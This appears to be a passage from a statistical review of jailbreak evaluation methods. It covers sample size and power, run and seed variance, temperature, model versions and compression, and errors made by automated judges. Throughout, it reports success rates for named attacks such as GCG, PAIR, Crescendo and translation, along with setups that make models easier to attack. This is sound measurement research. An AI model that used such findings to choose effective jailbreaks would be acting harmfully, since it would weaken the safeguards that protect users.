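Comparing models' harm rates requires larger samples when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate, from 1% of requests to 0.5%. On AdvBench's 520 requests, a model with the higher rate would give about five harmful responses on average and one with the lower rate fewer than three, a difference that chance can easily hide. In simulations, AdvBench had 22.6% power and HarmBench, with 400 requests, had 18.7%. The largest suite, with 2,100 questions, reached only 59.3%.

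A one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, would need about 3,679 requests per model to reach 80% power. A two-sided test, which can also detect whether the new model is worse, would need about 4,670.

These figures depend on Kaur's assumed harm rates, for which there is little published evidence. At an assumed rate of 8%, four of the eight suites had enough power to detect a halving of that rate. XSTest measures refusals of harmless requests and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so neither suite measures compliance with harmful requests.

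Most attack papers report success rates far above 1%, so Kaur's percentages don't describe the power of a typical comparison between attacks. They are more relevant to defences and the best-protected models. As defences improve, fewer failures remain to count, which makes it harder to show that the next defence is better.

### Requests that resemble one another

The calculations so far assume that each request adds independent information, but AdvBench contains near-duplicates that violate this assumption. If a model refuses one request for bomb-making instructions, it will probably refuse a slightly reworded version too, so the second refusal adds little information.

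Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If the requests fall into groups with an average of m members, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ, the correlation within groups, is 0 if outcomes within a group are no more alike than outcomes in different groups, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is roughly how many independent requests would carry the same information.

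Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with ρ = 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 520 requests would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones. With groups of ten and the same correlation, they would be equivalent to about 274. If the requests in each group of ten always had the same outcome, they would be equivalent to only 52. These group sizes and correlations are illustrative and were not measured on AdvBench.

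Researchers who cut AdvBench down to 50 distinct requests may therefore lose less information than one would expect from the smaller number of requests. How much they lose depends on ρ, which developers don't report either. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found that none included the information needed to calculate ρ.

Several responses to the same prompt form a group too. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 2 model, which Kaur examines, reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. The exact confidence interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report the total number of harmful responses, so a reader can't calculate their share. Even with that number, it would be wrong to treat the 1,640 responses as independent, because a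 prompt that produces one harmful response is more likely to produce another. On one of the four prompts, about half the sampled responses were harmful.

### When a small test set is enough

Beyer and colleagues criticize small test sets but also present the case for them. Strong attacks are expensive to run, so requiring thousands of requests would exclude many university groups. Small sets also let researchers try ideas quickly, and a few dozen requests are enough to show a large effect. Beyer and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose attacks, tailored to each model, reached very high success rates on 50 requests. If an attack succeeds on all 50, the exact confidence interval for its success rate is 93% to 100%, which is precise enough for almost any purpose.

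The sample size formula supports this argument. The table gives the number of requests per model needed to detect a halving of the success rate with 80% power, using separate samples and a two-sided test.

| Change in success rate | Requests needed per model |
|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | about 40 |
| 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| 8% to 4% | about 550 |
| 1% to 0.5% | about 4,670 |

A test set of 50 requests is large enough to show that a defence cuts a 60% success rate in half, but too small to rank two attacks whose success rates differ by ten points. Many papers present their results in tables that encourage readers to make that kind of ranking.

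Careful selection can also make a small test set more informative. Beyer and colleagues mention research in which models' scores on 100 well-chosen questions closely predicted their scores on a general knowledge test with more than 15,000. It is less clear that this approach would work for jailbreaks than for tests of ability, because a new attack may succeed on different requests from earlier ones. Beyer and colleagues propose that each test set include a small fixed subset for use during development, with papers still expected to use the full set for their main claims. They acknowledge that reviewers might come to accept results from the subset alone.

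In the *GuidedBench* paper, Huang and colleagues give the most specific defence of a moderately sized test set, arguing that their 200 requests are enough. They used a bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling. For each of a range of sample sizes, they drew 1,000 random samples from the existing requests, with repeats allowed, and calculated the success rate for each sample. With 200 requests, the 95% interval had an average width of 6.21 percentage points. They state that gaps between distinct methods typically exceed ten points, and that their test set has more than 90% power to detect gaps of that size.

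The average confidence interval in *GuidedBench* is 6.21 points wide, which is too narrow for an ordinary attack success rate. A 50% rate from 200 yes-or-no outcomes has an interval about 14 points wide, more than twice that average. With the same number of outcomes, a 6.21-point interval would fit a rate of only about 5%.

The *GuidedBench* intervals are narrow for two reasons. First, its success rates are low, with averages for the ten attacks ranging from 0.35% to 29.45%. Second, it gives partial credit. Each request has a list of facts or steps that a harmful answer would need to contain, and the score is the fraction of them that the response includes. These scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average, so the average is more precise.

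The power claim is correct for a ten-point gap when the intervals are this narrow. But for two attacks with yes-or-no scoring and success rates near 50%, testing each on 200 requests gives only about 52% power to detect the same gap. The bootstrap result therefore doesn't justify using 200 requests in papers with conventional scoring and higher success rates.

The claim about typical gaps is also doubtful. Among the paper's ten attacks, 22 of the 45 possible pairs have average scores more than ten points apart, but the largest gap between neighbours in the ranking is 6.5 points. The smallest, between DeepInception (8.68%) and GCG (8.57%), is about a tenth of a point. The test set can separate the strongest attacks from the weakest, but much of the order in between is uncertain.

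### Checking whether a spread exceeds chance

Some rows in a results table will have higher values than others even if every row has the same true rate. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by luck. With 30 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, uses McNemar's tests with a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are several comparisons. It applies the correction within groups of three comparisons, which it acknowledges is more lenient than correcting for all of the roughly thirty tests it ran.

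*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) gives a worked example of how to check whether differences in attack success between cities could be due to chance. Pal sent the same jailbreak prompts to several models through internet connections that appeared to come from five cities. Three models had complete results.

| Model | Tokyo | Mumbai | San Francisco | Moscow | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
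| Phi-3.5-mini | 29.1% | 31.4% | 27.8% | 33.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 44.7% | 46.1% | 51.2% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.1% | 14.6% | 10.4% |

The differences between cities in this table, including Moscow's, could be due to chance. Pal calculated how far the rates would spread if location made no difference. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard deviation between cities was 2.3 points, exactly what sampling error would produce with 400 independent responses per city. With that much noise, the highest and lowest of five cities with the same true rate would differ by more than five points on average, and the observed difference was 5.9. The other two models gave similar results.

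This comparison is partly circular, because Pal chose the figure of 400 responses to match the observed spread. A permutation test doesn't need that figure. Pal shuffled the city labels among the runs, three per city, 5,000 times and recorded the spread each time. If location mattered, the real labels should give an unusually large spread, but between 18% and 31% of the shuffles, depending on the model, produced a spread at least as large.

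Moscow still had the highest rate for all three models. If location had no effect, the chance of one city ranking first all three times would be 1/25, or 4%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pal noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and some other striking pattern could have turned up instead. Combining the p-values from the three permutation tests gives a combined p-value of about 0.19.

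The study can't show that location has no effect. It could reliably detect a single unusual city only if that city's rate differed from the others by about five to eight percentage points, and Moscow's lead was smaller. The study also accessed all three models through an intermediary service, which may have hidden the city from the company running the model. Pal notes that comparing the cities prompt by prompt would have more statistical power, and names this as the next step.

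## Single runs, changing models and unrecorded settings

A confidence interval from one experiment shows how much the success rate might change with different requests, but not how much it might change if the same researchers ran the whole attack again, or if someone else ran it a year later on a model with the same name.

### Requests, responses and runs

An attack's success rate depends on which requests are in the test set and on random variation in the model's responses. It can also vary between runs of the same attack, because many attacks make random choices as they search for a prompt, and two complete runs can end with prompts of very different quality.

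Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. If request i succeeds with chance pᵢ, and the average of these chances is p, then

p(1 − p) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The usual standard error is calculated from the left side, so an ordinary confidence interval accounts for both the choice of requests and the randomness of individual responses, even if the researchers collected only one response to each request.

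A confidence interval calculated from a single run doesn't account for variation between runs when a run's random choices affect every request together. Suppose an attack searches for one piece of text and adds it to every request. Half of its runs find a text that works on 70% of requests, and the other half find one that works on 40%, so the attack's average is 55%. A team that runs it once and gets the better text will see about 70 successes in 100, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 60% to 79%. A team that gets the worse text will see about 40, with an interval of 30% to 50%. Neither interval includes 55%. Testing 10,000 requests would only narrow the first team's interval around 70%, which is the success rate of its text rather than the attack's average.

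Some attacks start a new search for each request, so the ordinary confidence interval covers random variation between searches. It still doesn't cover the effects of the software and the model version, because these affect every request at once.

Wang points out that the spread between repeated runs of an attack on the same requests does not show how the result would change with other requests.

### How often the answer changes

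*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much a model's responses to the same request vary without any attack. Four downloadable models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded 20 times to each of 876 plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (A seed is a number that sets a program's random choices, so changing it can change the response.) A language model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

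Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. Some of those changes come from mixing temperatures, so the next table shows how often the label changed among the five responses at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
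| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the label for a single response matched the most common of the five labels 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single response's label was itself one of the five. The unstable requests were concentrated among those that seemed to ask for copyrighted text, 89% of which had highly unstable labels, compared with 22% of those about hacking.

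Larsen concludes that testing each request once is unreliable. That is fair for any single request, but the overall success rate is less affected because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. If 24% of requests had an even chance of succeeding on each try and the rest never changed, random variation in the responses would move the rate on 100 requests by only about 2.4 percentage points (one standard deviation). The full standard error of a rate near 50% on 100 requests is five points.

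### Prompts that work only some of the time

An attacker who finds a working prompt may want to use it again. *The Great Pretender*, by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of the chip company Qualcomm, describes a prompt that worked in only five of ten attempts on the model it targeted, although the attack behind it had a published success rate of 80%. The researchers present this as the puzzle that led to their study, not as an average from their experiments.

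They tested four attacks on five downloadable models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using requests from JailbreakBench. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N and Crescendo, which works over several turns of conversation. The experiments used five random seeds and two judges, both versions of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard.

The paper proposes a measure called Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a prompt as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict every time. If rⱼ is 1 when verdict j is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, then for k verdicts

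CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

The success rate is the share of prompts that succeed in all k tries, so setting k to 1 gives the ordinary one-shot rate. A best-of-K rate, by contrast, requires only one success. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, the rates didn't fall, so they attribute the whole drop to randomness in the judge. This implies that the judge was rescoring the same saved responses, since new responses from the target model would have varied even with a consistent judge. The experiment therefore measures how often verdicts change, but not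 how often a prompt would work a second time.

The paper also concludes that ordinary one-verdict rates are inflated by 12 to 24 points, but this doesn't follow, because part of the drop comes from the stricter rule. If the judge passes a truly harmful response 93% of the time, that response will pass ten times in a row only 48% of the time. Averaging the ten verdicts would have reduced the noise without changing the standard for success.

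The judge's temperature still matters, but papers rarely report it. Raising it from 0 to 1.0 lowered the success rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop was for Crescendo, whose ten-verdict rate fell from 86% to 32%.

Across the five seeds, success rates varied by up to 20 points for most combinations and by 50 points for one. These gaps probably overstate the variation in a normal experiment. Monteuuis and colleagues say they used only ten prompts in this test, so one changed verdict moved the rate by ten points. However, an appendix gives the number of prompts as 1,000. If chance affects each prompt independently, a test with 100 prompts would show gaps about a third as large as one with ten. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same across seeds.

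### Always choosing the likeliest word

Researchers can remove most of the randomness from a model's responses by setting its temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word every time. Beyer and colleagues describe this as the dominant practice in jailbreak research. It makes results easier to repeat, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so their users see variation that these tests leave out.

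Suppose a model's next word decides whether it refuses, with a 60% chance of a word that begins a refusal and a 40% chance of one that begins a harmful answer. At temperature 0 the model always picks the likelier word, so it would refuse every time and researchers would record a failed attack. In a product that samples words according to these chances, four users in ten would get the harmful answer. If the chances were reversed, researchers would record a success for a prompt that fails four times in ten in the product.

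Testing at temperature 0 can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. When Monteuuis and colleagues raised the target model's temperature from 0 to 1.0, success rates changed by up to 18 points in no consistent direction. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, and suggests that more random responses may have been less coherent. A test at temperature 0 also can't show how often a given prompt would succeed in normal use.

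Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical responses either, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial Anthropic models at temperature 0. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The low percentages in the temperature 0 row above suggest that most differences in wording don't change the verdict.

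### One attack in six setups

Two careful teams can also get different success rates because their software differs. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the automated search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, on Llama 3.1 8B with the first 100 HarmBench requests. They tried several reasonable setups and counted a request as a success if any prompt found during the search worked.

| Setup | Success rate |
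|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit numbers | 77% |
| Default chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Token filter from a widely used version of GCG | 78% |
| Filter that allows unusual characters | 73% |
| 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A chat template is the hidden formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The token filter removes pieces of text that the search shouldn't use, such as those markers. Storing the model with 8-bit numbers saves memory but makes its calculations less precise. A system message is a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts.

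The 47% result is clearly different from the rest. Beyer and colleagues included it to show why researchers should use a system message when the developer calls for one. The other five setups range from 71% to 85%, and the evidence that they differ from each other is weaker. If their results came from separate samples of 100 requests, chance alone would produce at least this much spread about 16% of the time. All five setups used the same requests, so a paired analysis might find clearer differences, but the paper gives only one rate per setup. Without a second run of the reference setup, readers can't tell how much of the 14-point range comes from the settings rather than from randomness in the search.

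A second experiment found a larger effect from an easily missed detail. Llama 2 starts every reply with an invisible space. The team's version of GCG succeeded on 91% of requests after 250 steps when it accounted for this space, and on 63% when it didn't. Overlooking the space in the attack code would have made Llama 2 look safer.

Mistakes can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Beyer and colleagues found that popular versions of GCG often fail to remove special markers and other sequences that nobody could produce by typing. An attack that depends on these sequences doesn't threaten a product that accepts only ordinary text.

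### Models that change under the same name

A product name such as GPT-4o covers several versions of a model, and the developer may update the model without changing the name. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a study for the 2026 NDSS security conference, examined how often papers fail to identify the version they tested. It reviewed 72 papers published in 2023 and 2024 at leading security and software engineering conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, including possible overlap between training and test data and conclusions about models that the researchers hadn't tested.

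Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. The most common pitfall was a missing or incomplete description of the model. It applied fully to 53 papers and partly to nine others, and none of them discussed it.

These figures cover more than jailbreak research. Only about half of the papers concern the security or safety of language models, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding software bugs. The review leaves out machine learning conferences, where many jailbreak papers appear. The count of pitfalls also includes cases the reviewers considered likely but couldn't confirm.

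Evertz and colleagues then tested how much the model version matters. They gave each model a secret key, told it not to reveal the key, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time on the January 2024 version. If a paper gives only the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers can't tell which version was tested. The success rates on two versions of GPT-4, 9.56% and 8.05%, were close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

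For downloadable models, the team varied the level of compression, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Ollama and TheBloke are two public sources of compressed models.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
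| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Heavy compression made some models much easier to attack, but it made Llama 2 from Ollama harder to attack. Reporting the compression level doesn't fully specify the model, since 8-bit CodeLlama leaked the key 14.3% of the time in one source's version and 63.3% in the other's. Leaking a key is a different failure from answering a harmful request, so these effects may not be the same size in jailbreak tests.

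Version changes can also affect the judge. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published hate speech detector that runs on GPT-4. It caught 82% of the hateful posts with one version of GPT-4 and 41% with another.

Commercial developers also have a reason to block published attacks. Chao and colleagues reported in the JailbreakBench paper that GCG prompts found on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 4% against GPT-4. When they retested the prompts on 5 June 2024, after releasing them, the success rate on GPT models had fallen to about 5%. The fall must have been on GPT-3.5, because the GPT-4 rate was already low. They think OpenAI probably patched the weakness.

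Their software specifies a dated version, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106. If they used that version both times, naming it wasn't enough to make the result repeatable. OpenAI may have changed a filter outside the model. The later figure doesn't prove the first one wrong. It applies only to the old prompts, and a new search might have found others that still worked.

### What repetition costs

The main objection to repeated runs is the computation, time and money they require, which vary enormously between attacks. Beyer and colleagues report that GCG, with its usual settings, needs 256,000 passes through the target model for each request. Five complete runs on 100 requests would therefore need 128 million passes. PAIR requires far less. Robey (2024) reports in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that a successful PAIR jailbreak takes 34 seconds and costs about three cents on average. At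 that rate, five runs on 100 requests would take under five hours and cost about $15, though failed searches and more expensive models would raise the total.

Researchers can often learn about variation between runs without doing several full runs. Suppose the attack's true success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of eight points, and testing 100 requests adds a standard error of five points. The combined error depends on how the researchers divide the requests among runs.

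| Design | Requests attacked in total | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| One run on 100 requests | 100 | 9.4 points |
| One run on 400 requests | 400 | 8.4 points |
| Four runs on the same 100 requests | 400 | at most 6.4 points |
| Four runs, each on a different 25 requests | 100 | 6.4 points |

The last design attacks no more requests than the first, but its error is about a third smaller. The spread of its four rates also gives a rough estimate of the total uncertainty. It avoids much extra work only if most of the work goes into attacking individual requests. An attack that relies mostly on one shared search would take nearly four times as much work to run four times.

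Collecting more responses to a finished prompt takes even less compute. Generating ten responses of 500 tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 5,000 passes through the model, or 2% of the compute for one GCG search. The responses show how reliably that prompt works, but not whether another search would have found a better one.

When estimating a single success rate, testing more requests usually helps more than collecting more responses to each one. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this on a coding test. Repeated scores on the same problem had correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, so unlimited repetition would remove only 5% to 41% of the variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that spreading a fixed budget over more questions and prompt wordings roughly halved the error on a general knowledge test.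 Jailbreak researchers may run out of requests sooner, since JailbreakBench has only 100, and repeating requests is then the better use of money.

Repeating each question helps more when two systems answer the same questions, because comparing them question by question already removes much of the variation in difficulty. On a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if researchers treat the results as separate samples. Pairing the answers lowers this to eight points, and also averaging several answers to each question lowers it to between two and four. The same calculation applies to jailbreaks, but nobody has shown that the gain is as large.

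Recording the settings takes almost no effort. Evertz and colleagues ask for the exact model version, the date and method of access, the level of compression, the prompt format and the settings for generating text. Monteuuis and colleagues add the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts behind each success. Commercial models may change before anyone can repeat the test, but researchers can also save every prompt and response, as JailbreakBench does for the attacks it collects, so that others can at least check the scoring.

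## How judges decide that an attack worked

Two judges can score the same responses and produce very different success rates. Researchers have used four kinds of judge: keyword rules, trained classifiers, prompted language models and people.

A keyword rule counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, such as "I cannot". The rule takes very little computation, but it can count an unhelpful response as a success because it avoids the listed phrases, or a full answer as a failure because it begins with an apology. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a persuasion attack that scored zero on every model under a keyword rule and up to 43% under another judge.

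Developers train a classifier on labelled examples of harmful and harmless responses. HarmBench, for instance, uses a version of Llama 2 13B trained this way. A prompted language model is a general model, such as GPT-4, that receives the request, the response and written scoring instructions. Human judgment is the standard for both kinds of automated judge, but human judges are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree.

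*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. The percentages it reports correspond to these counts.

| Judge | Successes reported | Real successes missed | Failures wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 38 | | |
| GPT-4 | 36 | 5 of 38 | 3 of 62 |
| Keyword rule | 66 | 5 of 38 | 33 of 62 |

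GPT-4 gave eight wrong verdicts, but the attack success rate it gave is off by only two points, partly because its two kinds of error cancel out. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a judge can match the human success rate and still disagree with people about individual responses.

### Refusal, specificity and convincingness

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* introduced a widely used scoring scheme meant to measure how much a response would help an attacker. A language model first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The software rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1.

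score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The judge codes a refusal as 1 and any other response as 0, and a refusal always gets a final score of zero. If the model doesn't refuse, ratings of 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness convert to 0.75 and 0.5, which average to a final score of 0.625. The instructions tell the judge to treat a response with no specific, useful information as a refusal, which should catch polite but empty answers. They don't require the information to be correct, so fluent instructions that would never work can still score well.

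The scheme has two versions. One gives the written instructions to a large commercial model. The other is a small classifier, built on Google's Gemma 2B and trained on about 15,000 responses that the first version had scored. Any mistakes in those scores were therefore part of its training data.

To test both versions, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 17 attacks on four models and took the median rating as the true score. The table shows each judge's average error on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows how well the judge's ranking of the attacks matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

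| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's scoring instructions | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted model | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Under the keyword rule, attacks that people considered weak tended to rank higher than those they considered strong. The comparison favours StrongREJECT somewhat, because it measures agreement with StrongREJECT's own definition of success, and some of the other judges used a different one. But the HarmBench classifier, which another team built, did nearly as well.

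### How errors change the success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The responses that a judge passes are a mixture of both, so on average

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

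true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a paper reports a 30% success rate, and its judge marks 90% of real successes and 15% of failures as successful. The true rate is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. In 100 responses, the judge would have marked 18 of the 20 real successes and 12 of the 80 failures as successful.

The same judge would understate a very high success rate, reporting 82.5% if 90% of responses were real successes. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is 60%, so the judge overstates lower rates and understates higher ones.

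If the judge's error rates are the same for every attack, the order of the attacks doesn't change. The gaps between them are multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so if that difference is 0.75, a true lead of ten points is measured as 7.5. Rankings can be wrong when the judge makes more mistakes on one attack's responses than on another's.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply with half of the harmful requests, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. It recognizes 76% of successful attacks on the first model and counts 16% of failures as successes. For the second model, those rates are 90% and 30%. The reported success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, although the models are equally safe.

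An automated judge also seems to have exaggerated o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenAI's comparison on the StrongREJECT requests. The difference was significant under the automated judge's ratings. When OpenAI had people check the responses, the share judged safe rose by 4.5 points to 92% for o1 and by 11.1 points to 90% for Claude. Beyer and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.38 for the human figures, so o1's lead on this test set could easily be due to chance.

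Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. In a paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, an attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

### Correcting the rate

Researchers who know their judge's error rates can use the formula to correct a result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. People label a sample of responses, and the researchers estimate TPR and FPR from the labels and put the estimates into the formula.

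The correction removes the bias but makes the result less precise. Suppose the 30% in the example came from 100 responses, and the researchers estimated the judge's error rates from 50 real successes and 50 failures. The standard error rises from 4.6 percentage points for the uncorrected rate to 8.2 for the corrected rate, which then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 36%. Much of the extra uncertainty comes from the estimate of FPR, because most of the responses are failures. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a few responses of each kind first, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

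Borrowing error rates from an earlier study of the same judge saves labour, but those rates may not match the judge's error rates in the new study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the effect of a mismatch is proportional to 1 / (TPR − FPR), so it can be severe when the judge is weak. Suppose the true success rate is 20% and the borrowed FPR is five points too low. The corrected rate is about 25% with the judge from the example, but 40% with a weak judge that catches 60% of successes and has a borrowed FPR of 40%.

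A judge's scores can still need correcting when the judge agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated researchers applying significance tests directly to a judge's scores. They too often found differences that weren't real, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". The risk remained for yes-or-no verdicts. Arawjo's remedy also uses a small sample of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and adjust the test for it.

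### Mistakes over many attempts

False successes add up when an attack is tried repeatedly on the same request. If a judge has a 2% false positive rate and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 responses is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An attack that truly succeeded on 20% of requests would then appear to succeed on about 71%, assuming the judge caught every real success. In practice, the mistakes may not be independent, and the total effect could then be smaller. For example, a judge that repeatedly misreads one model's way of refusing will make many errors on some requests and few on others.

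Checking a judge on 100 responses isn't enough to rule out small error rates. In the comparison with the three experts, GPT-4 wrongly marked three of 62 failed attacks as successes, which is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Even a judge that made no mistakes on those 62 could have a false positive rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, it would produce at least one false success on 95% of requests after 50 independent failed tries at each.

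*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in real data. Its researchers ran five attacks on four downloadable models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected 6,642 human labels. In one case, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the automated judge but the lowest after correcting for the judge's mistakes. The correction multiplied the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of responses it counted as successes that really were. This probably lowers the rate too much when the judge counts several responses to one request as successes. If only 22% of such responses are real successes, five independent ones would include at least one real success 71% of the time.

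The paper's title refers to another result. Four common judges averaged only 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures) on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would average 50%. However, people labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had already judged successful, so the sample contained few plain refusals, which are easy to score. The result shows that judges do badly on responses that look like successes, and doesn't contradict the much higher accuracy that other studies found on ordinary samples.

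The paper also contradicts itself on how many of the passed responses were real successes. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, when those counts work out to 22% and 78%. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper says that responses became rarer as their harm ratings rose. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the passed responses were false successes.

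### Eight attacks under three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge affects the ranking of attacks. They tried each of eight attacks with 50 requests on each of three models, for a total of 150 cases per attack. The three judges were a keyword rule, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. The classifier came from Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper on text-generation settings and was trained on pairs of responses in which people had picked the more helpful or less harmful one.

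| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (layered fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
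| Example dialogues | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranked first under the keyword rule and last under Qwen3, where it did worse than the plain requests. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A keyword rule passes such a response because it contains no refusal. The trained classifier also passed 40 of the 50 responses, including at least 21 of the 31 translations. The StrongREJECT team also found mostly empty or incoherent answers when it tried to reproduce an earlier translation attack.

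No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier gave translation a much higher success rate than Qwen3 did, but it counted no successes for DeepInception, in which the attacker asks for harmful content as part of a story. The classifier may have missed harmful content within the stories, or Qwen3 may have been too generous. The table can't show which, because it has no human labels for the individual responses.

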